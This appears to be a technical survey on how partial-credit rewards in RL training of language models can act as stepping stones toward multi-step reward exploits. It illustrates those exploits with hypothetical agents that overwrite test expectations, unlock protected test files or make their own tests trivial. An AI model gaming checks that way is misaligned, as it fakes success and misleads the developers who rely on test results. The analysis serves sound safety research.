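# Partial-credit rewards as stepping stones toward multi-step reward exploits

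## Graded rewards, binary rewards and exploits that take several steps

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the *reward*. Developers of large language models use this method late in training, once a model can already write fluent text, to improve its mathematics, programming and use of software tools. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt, from the prompt to the final score. The model's *policy* is its current set of probabilities for choosing each next word or action.

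In this kind of training, the model is not shown correct solutions. The algorithm can reinforce only behavior that appears in the rollouts, so learning depends heavily on how the reward ranks failed attempts. A program that passes six of its ten tests might score 0 under a binary reward and 0.6 under a graded one. The graded reward can help a model learn tasks that it cannot yet complete. It may also help a model learn a cheat that takes several steps, if completing only some of them already earns reward.

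### How a score becomes a change in the model

A reward of 0.6 is good on a task where other attempts earn 0.2 but poor on one where they earn 0.9. Training algorithms therefore use the *advantage*, which is how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the choices in that rollout more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect.

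Where does the baseline come from? An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second neural network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without the second network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. For one rollout in the group:

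advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the basic version, every word fragment in a rollout receives the advantage of the whole rollout. If an agent makes twenty moves and ends with a high score, all twenty become more likely, including any that contributed nothing. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with a separate reward for each step of reasoning, where the advantage at any point is the sum of the normalized rewards for the current step and all later ones. An early move therefore gets credit for later rewards too.

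### Binary, pass-rate, rubric and shaped rewards

A *binary reward* is full if an attempt meets every test or criterion and zero otherwise. A *graded reward*, also called "partial credit", can take values between failure and full success. The simplest graded reward for programming is the *pass-rate reward*, the number of tests passed divided by the total number of tests. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines both rewards from this fraction, with the binary reward equal to 1 if the fraction is 1 and 0 otherwise. A program that passes six of ten tests therefore gets a pass-rate reward of 0.6 and a binary reward of 0.

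Put that program in a group with three others, which pass four, four and two tests, and the formula for the advantage gives the following:

| Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage under binary reward | Pass-rate reward | Advantage under pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +1.41 |
| 4 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.41 |

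The binary reward leaves the model as it was. The pass-rate reward moves it towards the first program and away from the last.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between rewards and keeps only their relative sizes. Four rollouts that scored 0.42, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38 would receive exactly the same advantages as the four in the table. A very small partial reward can therefore produce a full-sized update, provided little else separates the rollouts in the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias. When the model gets a question nearly always right or nearly always wrong, the rewards have a low standard deviation, which makes the advantages larger. For example, a single success among eight rollouts with a binary reward has an advantage of about 2.65. Some algorithms leave out this division. REINFORCE leave-one-out,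 which Li and colleagues use alongside GRPO, only subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, so a small partial reward produces a small update.

Many tasks have no tests to run, so developers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one particular prompt, and a judge (usually another language model) marks which criteria the answer satisfies. A *rubric reward* adds up the points. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a known pitfall has a weight of 0.9. An answer that satisfies one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one would score 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the formula gives a binary reward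 when there is only one criterion.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a slightly different formula, in which some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights, and an answer earns the points for a fault when the judge finds that the fault is absent. A nearly empty answer has little room for faults, so it can earn part of the reward while completing almost none of the task.

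A *shaped reward* adds rewards for intermediate steps or states to the task reward. *OpenReward* (2025), for example, trains a model to judge long pieces of work and also rewards it for using tools while judging. The paper warns that reward hacking is a particular danger when intermediate rewards guide behaviour over several steps, so it rewards tool use only if the final judgement is correct.

Real rewards often combine these types. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a coding agent on requests to change existing software. Their reward is the fraction of requested checks that the new code passes, so passing 3 of 12 gives 0.25. But on tasks that come with tests of the software's existing behaviour, failing any of those tests makes the whole reward zero, even if the code passes every requested check. The reward is therefore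 graded on the requested checks and binary on the existing tests, and whether it rewards part of an exploit depends on which of the two the exploit affects.

### Why developers pay for partial success

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical paper on imperfect rewards, considers whether an output that satisfies one of two constraints should earn 0.5 or nothing. The usual argument for 0.5 is that when a task is so hard that no output satisfies both constraints, a binary reward gives every output 0 and can't distinguish the better ones.

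If every rollout in a group has the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a short proof of this. The result holds whether every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, but the paper treats the *all-fail group*, in which no rollout earns a binary reward, as the more important case. In such a group, the model has not yet produced anything for the binary reward to strengthen.

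Such groups are common. If each rollout succeeds with probability *q*, a group of *G* rollouts has no contrast with probability *q*^G + (1 − *q*)^G. Mehta and colleagues calculate that, with groups of eight, 43% have no contrast when the model succeeds once in ten attempts, and 66% when it succeeds once in twenty. At one success in a hundred, the same formula gives 92%. A binary reward therefore most often provides no training signal on the tasks where the model has the most left to learn, and the developer still pays for the computation. A graded reward lets the algorithm rank failures against one another, but only experiments can show whether that ranking leads towards a complete solution.

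Several projects use partial credit. Li and colleagues list Xiaomi's MiMo, which weights tests by difficulty and gives credit for parts of a problem; PRIME, which uses the fraction of tests passed as its outcome reward for code; and DELTA, which starts with pass rates and later switches to a binary reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook on failed training runs, recommends partial credit when the reward stays at zero. It then recommends making reward conditional on correctness once the model has begun to game a reward with several components. Anyone who follows both recommendations is treating partial credit as useful but risky.

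### Reward hacking, and exploits with more than one step

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward by behaviour that the designer would not want. An *exploit* is a specific way of doing this in a given environment, such as editing a test file so that a broken program passes. Reward hacking happens because a reward has to be something a machine can compute, which is always simpler than what the designer had in mind. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the true objective and the measured reward the "proxy gap".

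Definitions of reward hacking differ in how much harm they require. Wang and colleagues define it as training that shifts a model towards outputs that maximize the measured reward while performance on the true objective gets worse. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) requires only that the underlying capability stay flat. A wider definition, based on what the designer would want, suits partial exploits better. An agent that repairs half of a bug and fakes the remaining test results may have improved, but its designer would still object. Researchers distinguish real success from faked success with *held-out tests*, which play no part in the training reward.

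*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases of reward hacking by where the fault lies. In some cases the scoring rule is wrong, so behaviour that is valid under the rule doesn't serve the purpose of the task. In others the rule is reasonable, but the agent finds a bug or omission in the environment that lets it bypass the challenge. The paper describes the boundary between the two as fuzzy. Partial credit can matter in both kinds of case, since a badly chosen rubric item and an unprotected test file both let an agent earn points for something other than doing the task.

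The definition of a multi-step exploit comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a training method against such exploits and tests it in three artificial environments. In a single-step exploit, the policy takes one undesired action and receives a high reward. A multi-step exploit is an undesired strategy that achieves a high return (the total reward over the whole rollout) and includes at least two steps that were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient for the overall return".

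A "step" here ends when the agent receives a reward, or a response from the environment that its next action could depend on. A long program that a model writes in one go is therefore a single step, however many tricks it contains. An agent that changes a file, reads the result and then changes another file has taken two steps.

Under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, a step that is insufficient for the *overall* return may still earn *part* of it. Suppose a coding task has ten tests, split evenly between two files, and the agent can overwrite the expected answers. Editing one file makes five tests pass, and editing both makes all ten pass. Both edits are necessary for the full return and neither is sufficient, so together they are a multi-step exploit. But under a pass-rate reward, the first edit alone earns 0.5. This makes it a *stepping stone*, a partial version of the behaviour that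 earns reward in its own right and makes the fuller version easier to reach.

In a variant of the example, the expected answers sit in one locked file, which the agent must first unlock and then overwrite. Unlocking is a *setup step*, an early action whose value to the exploit comes entirely from what it makes possible later. It changes no test result, so it earns zero under the pass-rate reward, just as it does under the binary reward, and partial credit does not help the agent toward this exploit. A graded reward helps with a multi-step exploit only if an intermediate step happens to raise the score.

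### The claim

The claim under examination is that graded rewards can reinforce individual steps of an exploit, making each step more common before any rollout has contained the whole exploit. With binary rewards, according to the claim, the model has to complete the entire exploit in a single rollout before training can reinforce any of it.

The first part follows from the advantage formula, within limits. Prime Intellect names three conditions that drive reward hacking: the hack has to vary across the rollouts that the algorithm compares, the model must have some starting probability of producing it, and the reward for the intended task must not dominate the update. The same conditions apply to a single step of an exploit, which also has to compete with honest work. In the example with two test files, suppose that one rollout in a group of eight edits the first file and scores 0.5. If the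 other seven are honest attempts that score 0.2, the edit receives an advantage of +2.65. If they score 0.6, it receives −2.65, and training makes the edit rarer. Because graded rewards also give credit for partial solutions, training may favor honest work over the partial exploit on tasks where honest progress is easy.

Some developers rely on the second part in their designs. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* describes a coding model whose reward was positive only if a program passed all the sampled tests within a time limit. According to VentureBeat, this kept the model from learning tricks such as printing memorized answers to the public tests, or handling simple edge cases without solving the problem. A binary reward does withhold credit from tricks that pass only some of the tests, but if an exploit that passes them all appears in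 a rollout, the reward strengthens it as readily as it would a correct program.

Even for exploits that take several steps, the second part holds only if the complete exploit is rare enough that the model seldom finds it by chance, and if nothing else in training makes its pieces more common. Training sets often mix thousands of tasks, so the second condition can fail unnoticed. For example, if one task keeps all its tests in a single unprotected file, one edit to that file earns a binary reward of 1, and the model may carry the habit of editing test files over to tasks where the exploit takes two edits.

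## Theory: when payment for partial progress makes an exploit learnable

Suppose an exploit takes four steps, and at the start of training a model tries each of them with probability 0.02. If the four choices are independent, a single rollout contains the whole exploit with probability 0.02⁴, or 0.00000016. Under a binary reward, the first full success takes 6.25 million rollouts on average, and partial attempts get no reward. Now suppose the reward gives credit for each step and the model learns the steps in order. The first step appears after about 50 rollouts. Once training has made that step reliable, the second appears after about another 50, and so do the third and fourth in turn, so the waits total about 200 rollouts.

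Training also has to make each step reliable once it has been discovered. How long this takes depends on the learning rate and other settings. Even if each step needed 100 updates of 16 rollouts, discovering and reinforcing all the steps would take about 6,600 rollouts, almost a thousand times fewer than the 6.25 million needed on average for a first full success under the binary reward. Training with the binary reward would also have to continue after that first success. If one update doubled the probability of every step, to 0.04, the next full success would still take 390,625 rollouts on average.

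Each run in the coding experiments of Li and colleagues had 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of 786,432 rollouts. Even if every problem had offered the four-step exploit, a run of that size would have had only a 12% chance of producing it even once. But that chance depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the model tried each step with probability 0.1 instead of 0.02, the full exploit would appear once in 10,000 rollouts, and the same run would contain nearly 80 examples for a binary reward to reinforce.

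Multiplying the probabilities assumes that a model that has taken one step is no more likely than usual to take the next. This assumption fails if the model has already learned the exploit. Suppose it begins the exploit in 2% of rollouts and always finishes. Each step still appears in 2% of rollouts, as before, but so does the complete exploit, so a binary reward can reinforce it after about 50 rollouts. The graded reward no longer has an advantage. This case may be common, since language models learn from large amounts of text about software, some of it about ways to fool tests.

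Dependence between steps can also make the full sequence rarer than the product of the steps' separate probabilities. *h1* (2025), a paper on training models for longer chains of reasoning, joined school mathematics problems so that each one used the answer to the one before. The model solved 82.79% of single problems, so independence would predict 68.54% for chains of two and 56.75% for chains of three. It actually solved 35.06% and 20.07%. The paper attributes the difference to the additional skills that chains require, such as keeping track of intermediate values. If the later steps of an exploit depend on what the earlier ones produced, the wait under a binary reward could be longer than the product implies.

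Both cases depend on how often the starting model produces the entire sequence. According to *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), the less often it does, the more training ordinary GRPO-style methods need. The paper's own method avoids this by splitting a long problem into short blocks and training on those.

### Formal results on rewards that come only at the end

*h1* also formalizes the search calculation. It assumes that each step succeeds with some probability when all the earlier ones have succeeded, and calculates how many rollouts an update needs before the useful part of the gradient stands out from the noise. (The gradient is the direction and size of the change that would raise the expected reward.) With a single reward at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of rollouts times the chance of full success, so the number of rollouts has to grow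 exponentially with the number of steps. With a reward for each correct step that follows only correct steps, it only has to grow in proportion to the number of steps.

The proof depends on some strong simplifying assumptions. Each depth in the chain has its own parameters, so practice on early steps affects later steps only by making them easier to reach. Training never undoes what the model has learned. The rewards match the steps of the chain exactly, which is the least realistic assumption for an exploit, because designers reward intermediate steps with the intended task in mind and any match with the steps of an exploit is accidental.

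*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) considers a chain of states with four actions in each and a single reward at the far end. If the policy picks the action that leads forward with probability below one quarter in every state, the exact gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), where H measures the length of the chain. In a long chain, the gradient is therefore almost zero even though the policy is far from optimal. An estimate from samples would usually be exactly zero, because no attempt would reach the reward.

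This bound doesn't carry over directly to a four-step exploit. For the gradient, the proposition's conditions require a chain of at least about 560 states, and a language model that has read a lot of code will often give the right next action a probability well above one quarter. The result also applies only to algorithms that follow the policy gradient, including GRPO. According to the paper, algorithms that explore systematically can solve the same chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length, but GRPO doesn't explore this way.

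In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformer must apply a sequence of operations in the right order, and it is rewarded only if the final state is correct. It can learn short sequences, but beyond a critical length the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. Supervised training on the intermediate states can teach it longer sequences.

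But Huang and colleagues also show that a model can learn to solve long problems when it is rewarded for final success alone. If the training set contains problems of many lengths, the model learns the short ones first, and progress on them makes slightly longer ones learnable. Training improves smoothly when the lengths are closely spaced, but when there are large gaps between them, it stalls for long periods and then improves suddenly.

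The same could happen when a model carries a cheating habit over from easier tasks to harder ones. Binary rewards for exploits of one, two and three steps might prepare it for a four-step exploit that it would never have found from scratch. *h1* reports a similar effect on intended tasks, using chains of problems that grew longer during training and a reward only for the final answer. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.70% to 15.55%. When training used a uniform mixture of all lengths instead, accuracy on chains of two fell from 35.06% to 12.66%. Including easier exploits in the training set may therefore not be enough for a model to learn harder ones.

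Huang and colleagues assume that accidental shortcuts are rare, so a model that reaches the correct final answer has nearly always followed the intended steps. This assumption excludes reward hacking. To apply their theory to an exploit, one has to treat the exploit as the sequence the model is learning and assume that no easier cheat earns the same reward.

Other theorists have questioned whether rewards for individual steps help at all. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) consider a fixed collection of recorded attempts, each labeled only with its total reward. They fit a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the step rewards add up to the recorded totals. A learner can then use these estimates in place of real step rewards. They prove that this needs no more data than true step-by-step feedback would, up to factors polynomial in the number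 of steps.

This does not contradict the search calculation, because the theorem is about learning from attempts already collected. The amount of data it requires depends on a coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio between how often the policy of interest takes an action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data did. In the four-step example, suppose that the state includes a record of which steps the agent has already taken. A policy that always carries out the exploit then takes the last step in every rollout, while the starting policy gets that far once in 6.25 million, so the ratio is 6.25 million, and the rarity that makes the search long also raises the amount of data required. For language models the state is usually all the text so far, and Jia and colleagues note that in this setting their coefficient essentially becomes the much larger coefficient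 for whole trajectories.

In effect, their theorem also compares two graded rewards, rather than a binary reward with a graded one. One gives a separate reward for each step, and the other gives only the sum of those step rewards, so an attempt with half the steps right can still get half the total.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the question to an agent that gathers its own data. They give an algorithm that learns from total rewards in a polynomial number of attempts, provided that a moderate amount of data can cover the states and actions that matter. They also construct a two-step problem in which learning from totals takes a number of attempts exponential in the dimension of the reward function, while learning from step rewards takes only polynomially many. The difficulty comes from how complicated the reward is, so even a short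 exploit could in principle be very hard to learn from final scores alone. The construction doesn't show how often real exploits have this structure.

Together, these results support the basic mechanism. A policy gradient method learns very little from a reward that comes only at the end of a long and unlikely sequence, and payments along the way can remove the problem. However, all of the results assume that the payments lead towards the behaviour in question. Whether payment for a partial exploit leads towards the full exploit depends on the group of rollouts in which the partial exploit appears.

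### What GRPO does with a partial exploit

Take a group of 16 rollouts on one task, with 0.25 for each of the four steps of the exploit. If no rollout completes the exploit or solves the task, a binary reward gives all sixteen the same score, and GRPO makes no update. Under the graded reward, suppose that one rollout takes the first step and scores 0.25, while the other fifteen score 0. The mean is 0.0156, the standard deviation (calculated over the whole group) is 0.0605, and the advantage is

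(0.25 − 0.0156) ÷ 0.0605 = 3.87.

A rollout with the complete exploit, scoring 1 among fifteen zeros, would also get an advantage of 3.87, because its distance from the mean and the standard deviation would both be four times as large. GRPO therefore reinforces the first quarter of the exploit as strongly as it would reinforce the whole.

The same thing happens at each later stage. When every rollout includes the first step and scores 0.25, a single rollout that adds the second step scores 0.5 and again gets an advantage of 3.87, the largest possible in a group of 16. The advantage shrinks as the new step becomes more common, falling to 1 when half of the rollouts include it. By then, the model is taking the step often enough for some rollouts to include the next one as well.

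REINFORCE leave-one-out, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives the first step an advantage of 0.25 and the complete exploit 1, so it still reinforces a partial exploit, but less strongly than it would with the division. *VeRPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a reward scheme for code generation, also drops the division and would give advantages of 0.23 and 0.94. Li and colleagues suspect the division is why pass-rate rewards sped up early learning more under GRPO than under leave-one-out.

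All this assumes that the honest attempts score zero. If they earn partial credit too, it can have the opposite effect. In a group with one complete exploit that scores 1, seven honest rollouts at 0.2 and eight honest rollouts at 0.8, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.312, so the exploit gets an advantage of only 1.44. The eight better honest rollouts get 0.80 each, or 6.4 in total. Under a binary reward, all fifteen honest rollouts would score 0, and the exploit would have the only positive advantage in the group, at 3.87.

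The effect of a graded reward on exploits therefore depends on how far honest attempts get. When they make no progress, a graded reward can begin reinforcing a partial exploit that would earn nothing under a binary reward. But if honest attempts already get most of the way, a finished exploit receives less than half the reinforcement it would under a binary reward. This reduction matters only once a complete exploit has appeared, so the search calculation still applies.

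### An agent that writes its own tests

So far, every step of the exploit has earned either a fixed reward or nothing. Some steps instead change the chance of a reward later in the rollout, and even a binary reward can give partial credit for them.

Suppose an agent writes ten tests for its own code, and the reward depends on which tests the code passes. The code passes each genuine test with probability *q*, independently of the others. As a setup step, the agent can make a test trivial, so that any code passes it. Making one test trivial raises the expected pass rate by (1 − *q*)/10 and the chance of passing all ten by *q*⁹(1 − *q*).

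At *q* = 0.5, the first trivial test raises the expected pass rate by 0.05 but the chance of passing all ten by only 0.001, so it increases a pass-rate reward much more than a binary one. At *q* = 0.9, the gains are 0.01 and 0.039, so the binary reward increases more. The two gains are equal when *q* is about 0.77.

The table shows what happens as the agent makes more of the tests trivial.

| Trivial tests | Expected pass rate, *q* = 0.5 | Chance of passing all ten, *q* = 0.5 | Expected pass rate, *q* = 0.9 | Chance of passing all ten, *q* = 0.9 |
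|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.349 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.91 | 0.387 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.95 | 0.590 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.99 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

For weak code, the pass-rate reward rises by 0.05 for each trivial test. The binary reward stays almost flat for the first few trivial tests and then climbs steeply, with half of the total gain coming from the last one. An agent that writes weak code and makes only one or two tests trivial therefore learns very little from a binary reward. For strong code, the binary reward rises from the first trivial test.

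These raw gains overstate the binary reward's effect under GRPO, because binary scores also vary more across rollouts. At *q* = 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.48 for the binary reward and 0.09 for the pass rate. The first trivial test therefore raises the average score by about 0.08 standard deviations under the binary reward and 0.11 under the pass rate, so both rewards push the agent in the same direction about equally. At *q* = 0.5, the gains are 0.03 and 0.32 standard deviations, a tenfold difference.

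The example also assumes that tests fail independently, but in practice one bug often makes many tests fail at once. In the extreme case, where all the genuine tests pass or fail together, making the first nine tests trivial doesn't change the chance of passing all ten, and only making the last one trivial raises it. The pass-rate reward still rises at every step. The more closely the tests depend on the same bugs, the less a partial setup raises a binary reward.

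A binary reward withholds credit for partial exploits only while full success is rare. Once the model succeeds often, anything that makes success slightly more likely, including a partial exploit, increases the average reward.

### When one step leads to the next

These examples suggest that a partial exploit works as a stepping stone under four conditions. It must raise the score by itself, it must outscore the other rollouts in its group, the next step must be reachable from it, and the fuller exploit must score higher than the partial one.

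The coding task with two unprotected test files, each holding five of the ten tests, shows how each condition can fail. Overwriting the first file earns 0.5 by itself, but this edit's advantage becomes negative once the model's honest programs go from passing two tests to passing six. Training therefore reinforces the edit only for a limited time. If the model finds the second edit in that time, its score rises to 1, which no honest program can beat. Otherwise, the improvement in its honest programs may permanently keep it from learning the full exploit.

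On hard tasks, where honest attempts keep scoring near zero, the period has no obvious end. So partial exploits should spread most easily on the tasks where developers have the most reason to give partial credit.

Even if the first edit spreads, the agent might be unable to continue, for example because the environment locks all test files after the first change. Perhaps more often, the next step remains possible but the model stops trying it. Policies tend to lose variety quickly during reinforcement learning, as *h1* notes from earlier research. If the chance of the second edit falls from 0.02 to 0.002 while the first becomes habitual, the average wait for the second grows from 50 rollouts to 500.

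Partial successes on ordinary tasks can also lead to dead ends. Li and colleagues describe a program that had to compute, for every cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells. One attempt multiplied everything into a single enormous number and then divided. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, but no small fix could repair the method. Another attempt used the right method but contained a mistake, and it scored lower. The pass-rate reward pushed the model towards the first program and away from the second. Of 392 tasks without a fully correct rollout, Li and colleagues found 225 in which training reinforced at least one program with an unhelpful approach and discouraged at least one that was close to correct. Exploits can have the same problem. A cheat that gains 0.4 by special-casing the visible test inputs may not help the model learn one that requires replacing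 the test runner.

Finally, an agent can score higher by stopping halfway through an exploit than by completing it. Suppose that after the first edit, the agent writes honest code that passes 90% of the tests in the second file, for an expected score of 0.95. The second edit would raise the score to 1, but if that edit crashes the test runner one time in ten, the expected score is only 0.9. Training then settles on exploiting the first file and solving the second honestly, which is still a problem for the designer but isn't the multi-step exploit that the claim predicts.

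A *setup step* that earns no reward fails the first condition, and the search calculation shows how much longer the exploit then takes to learn. If the third step of the four-step exploit earns nothing until the fourth has followed it, the model still learns the first two steps in about 50 rollouts each. But it has to find the third and fourth together, which takes 1 ÷ 0.02², or 2,500 rollouts, so the total is 2,600 instead of 200. If only the fourth step earns a reward, the total returns to 6.25 million. The longest run of unrewarded steps accounts for almost all of the search time, so partial credit elsewhere in the exploit makes little difference.

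A setup step that *lowers* the score is a bigger obstacle. Suppose unlocking a protected file breaks one test in twenty, which lowers the score by 0.05. In a group of 16 rollouts that otherwise score the same, the one that unlocks the file gets an advantage of −3.87, because dividing by the standard deviation makes this small loss count as much as a large one. Training therefore makes the setup step rarer. If its probability falls to 0.002, the combination with the next step appears once in 25,000 rollouts. A binary reward would have given the whole group zero and left the setup step's probability unchanged, so only the graded reward protects against the exploit in this case.

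Setup steps can also become common for other reasons. Agents may unlock files and change settings during honest work, and the reward for that work then keeps those actions frequent. Because basic GRPO gives every action in a rollout the same advantage, an unrewarded step can also spread just by occurring often alongside something that is rewarded.

### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Reward shaping deliberately rewards intermediate states, and researchers knew early on how this could go wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because each lap earned it reward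 while it headed towards the goal and lost it none while it headed away.

An example in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how a bonus for progress can reward going back and forth. Every move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so going forward and back gives a net reward of 1. The agent can therefore always increase its total by going forward and back once more before finishing.

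The payments in this case were stepping stones toward the intended goal, but they turned into a better-paid alternative to it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to prevent this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a*, it receives an extra reward of

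F(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns the difference, and moving back costs the same amount.

With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a rollout of T moves form a telescoping sum, in which each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_T−1)] = Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

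The intermediate terms cancel, so a lap that returns to its starting point earns no extra reward, however much apparent progress it contains. In Klassen's example, going forward and back still reduces total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added rewards for partial progress.

If every rollout ends in the same final state with potential 0, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(*s*₀), whatever the agent did. Ng and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal with these rewards exactly when it is optimal without them. In any state, the extra rewards lower the long-term value of every action by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. The paper also proves that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other kind of extra reward can make a poor policy optimal in some environment.

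The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the original reward remains the best after shaping, whether or not the designer would approve of it. Suppose the original reward is 1 if all ten tests pass, and the potential is the fraction of tests that currently pass. An agent that overwrites the first test file immediately gets a shaping reward of 0.5, and it gets another 0.5 for overwriting the second. At the end of the rollout, the potential returns to 0 and the agent loses the shaping reward, but it keeps the original reward of 1. The complete exploit is optimal both with and without shaping. An agent that stops after the first edit ends up with a total of 0, so shaping at least gives it no reason to stop there.

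Meanwhile, the shaping may make the complete exploit easier to find. Laud and DeJong's *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (2003) attributes the benefits of shaping to how it focuses exploration on a critical part of the environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several algorithms, adding potential-based payments has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of each action's value. The potential is thus a hint about where to look. According to Klassen, learning becomes easy if the potential equals the value of each state under the best policy. When the best policy is an exploit, the most helpful potential rises along the path to it.

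How much shaping helps, however, depends on the learning algorithm. The bicycle agent learned with Sarsa, which updates its estimate of each action's value during the attempt. Such a learner can discover that a state is promising before it ever reaches the final reward. Basic GRPO uses only the total reward of each rollout. All the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so with γ = 1 and a common final potential, shaping adds the same constant to every total. This leaves the advantages unchanged, and a group in which every rollout fails still produces no update.

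A pass-rate reward resembles potential-based shaping without the final term that subtracts the reward given for partial progress. A rollout that ends with half of its tests passing keeps its 0.5. This lets GRPO learn from partial progress, but the theorem that shaping preserves the optimal policy no longer applies, so a policy that completes only half of an exploit can become the best one available.

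## Experiments on intended tasks: learning with and without intermediate rewards

According to the theory, rewarding partial progress helps only if it leads towards the full behaviour. Most tests of whether this happens in practice have used behaviour the researchers wanted, such as performing a logic function, writing a working program or giving a correct answer. On such tasks, the experimenter knows what the full behaviour looks like and can count how often it appears with and without rewards for its parts. These experiments test the mechanism by which partial credit could lead to exploits, but none of them looked for exploits.

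### Digital organisms and the EQU function

The clearest result comes from simulated evolution. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a software platform in which small self-copying programs, or "digital organisms", compete for processing time. Each population started as 3,600 copies of one 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else. Copying introduced random errors, and organisms with more processing time left more descendants.

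An organism earned extra processing time by computing logic functions on 32-bit strings. The hardest function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic operation in the instruction set is NAND ("not and"), and EQU needs at least five NANDs, coordinated with many other instructions. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

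Performing EQU multiplied an organism's processing time by 32. Eight simpler functions also earned something: two of them multiplied it by 2, two by 4, two by 8 and two by 16. Each payment was all or nothing, so a single wrong bit earned no reward for that function. The researchers then withdrew some or all of the payments for simpler functions:

| Functions that earned extra processing time | Populations that evolved EQU |
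|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row tried 21.5 million different programs on average, against 12.2 million in the populations with all the rewards, so a lack of searching doesn't explain their failure. Zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, but the difference from 46% is far too large to be chance.

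Simpler functions helped because EQU reused their parts. In the population the researchers studied most closely, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. A single mutation completed EQU, but only because selection had already assembled and kept nearly everything else it required.

No particular intermediate was essential. The middle row of the table covers 36 environments, each of which left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, and EQU evolved at least once in every environment. In the 23 populations that evolved EQU with all the rewards in place, the immediate parents of the first EQU performers could already compute between four and eight of the simpler functions, but each function was missing from at least one parent. This is discouraging for a designer who wants to block an exploit, because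 if many partial versions lead to the same behaviour, removing the reward for one of them may only slow learning.

Some harmful mutations were also stepping stones. In the closely studied population, one mutation destroyed the organism's ability to compute NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. The next mutation in that line produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful one, EQU disappeared. Across the 23 populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful in five cases, and EQU depended on it in three of those.

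When a setup step lowers the score, GRPO also makes it rarer without removing it. Such steps may survive more easily in evolution, because a harmful mutation can persist in one small branch of a population, while a language model in training has only one policy, and every update changes it.

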